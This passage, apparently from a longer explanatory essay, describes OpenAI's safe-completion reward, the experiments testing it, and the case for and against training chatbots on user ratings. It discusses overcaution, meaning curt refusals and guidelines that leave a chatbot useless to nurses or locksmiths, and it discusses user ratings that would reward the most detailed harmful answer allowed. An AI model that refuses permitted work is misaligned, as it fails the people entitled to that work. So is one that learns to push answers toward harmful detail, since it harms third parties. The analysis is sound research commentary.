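OpenAI's safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, try to make a safe response as useful as possible. For each safety-related prompt, one model scores the response's helpfulness, h, and another scores its compliance with OpenAI's written policy, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A response with a severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal might have s = 1 but h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with an explanation and a good alternative might get 0.6, because h also includes indirect help with the user's wellbeing and underlying goals.

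Multiplication acts much like a hard limit for severe violations but not for mild ones. A fully helpful answer that slightly breaks the policy, with s = 0.7, would earn 0.7 and beat the good refusal. Because h can't exceed 1, no amount of user enthusiasm could make up for a severe violation, though it could in the weighted sum.

OpenAI also changed the policy to focus on whether an answer would make harm materially easier. For example, ChatGPT may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information they ask for would otherwise be allowed.

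To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one to give safe completions and the other to either comply or refuse, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety information or alternatives a higher one.

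Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, confirmed the overall pattern on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| Comparison | Judged safe, comply-or-refuse training | Judged safe, safe completions | More helpful, comply-or-refuse training | More helpful, safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched experimental models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

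The new models' mistakes were usually less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the matched experiment is better evidence of the training's effect.

Safe completions should reduce the conflict with user ratings. In the earlier example of the jealous user, which uses invented scores, the safety bonus needed to cancel his preference for the steps falls from 0.7 with a one-line refusal to 0.5 with an offer of help and 0.2 with general remarks. A smaller bonus is easier to get right, and mistakes in applying it do less damage. But he still scores the steps above all three alternatives, so his ratings alone would train the chatbot to give them. The experiment in which people rated partial compliance found the same order, with full answers rated highest.

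OpenAI's reviewers preferred safe completions, but they hadn't sent the requests themselves and were comparing two safety-trained models. Their preference therefore doesn't show that someone who wants harmful details would choose a safe alternative instead.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously steers a model towards explanations and alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. That could suit plainly malicious requests, for which even a general answer may reveal too much. In both methods, developers' rules or existing safety training determine what the model withholds.

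### The case for user signals

The best argument for keeping user signals starts with how many there are. If a chatbot sent ten messages a week to each of 500 million users, and one message in a thousand received a heart, it would collect five million hearts a week. OpenAI's public survey produced at most about 20,000 rankings. Dai, Pan and colleagues call the cost of their kind of training substantial, and paying for five million labels a week would cost far more.

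Users also reveal problems that annotators rarely see, because annotators mostly judge prompts the developer has chosen. Users bring requests nobody anticipated, and they know what they were trying to do. Someone who follows bad advice may be the only person who learns that it failed. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it planned to extend its tests of the Model Spec with cases found through real-world use, and it drew the prompts for its safe-completion tests from ChatGPT traffic. User data can improve safety training even if the developer doesn't use thumbs-up ratings.

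Annotators aren't a perfect standard either. In Dai, Pan and colleagues' experiment, they agreed about safety only two-thirds of the time. A developer who relies on them alone may also miss that cautious guidelines are making the chatbot useless to nurses, novelists or locksmiths. Users' complaints provide a check on the guidelines that annotators following them can't.

Even so, supporters of these signals don't recommend using them alone. Han and colleagues consider hearts a practical measure of satisfaction and suggest using predicted hearts, alongside separate checks of safety, factuality and helpfulness, to decide which changes to release. They write that the heart score by itself would mainly reward a positive tone.

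Within a limit on harm, users could still teach a chatbot how to refuse. If the chatbot can't give the monitoring steps, the jealous user prefers general remarks or an offer of help to a curt apology or a lecture, which seems a good thing for the chatbot to learn. The risk is that he also prefers the most detailed answer the limit permits, so the developer would need to keep testing the safety check on the new answers the chatbot learns to give.
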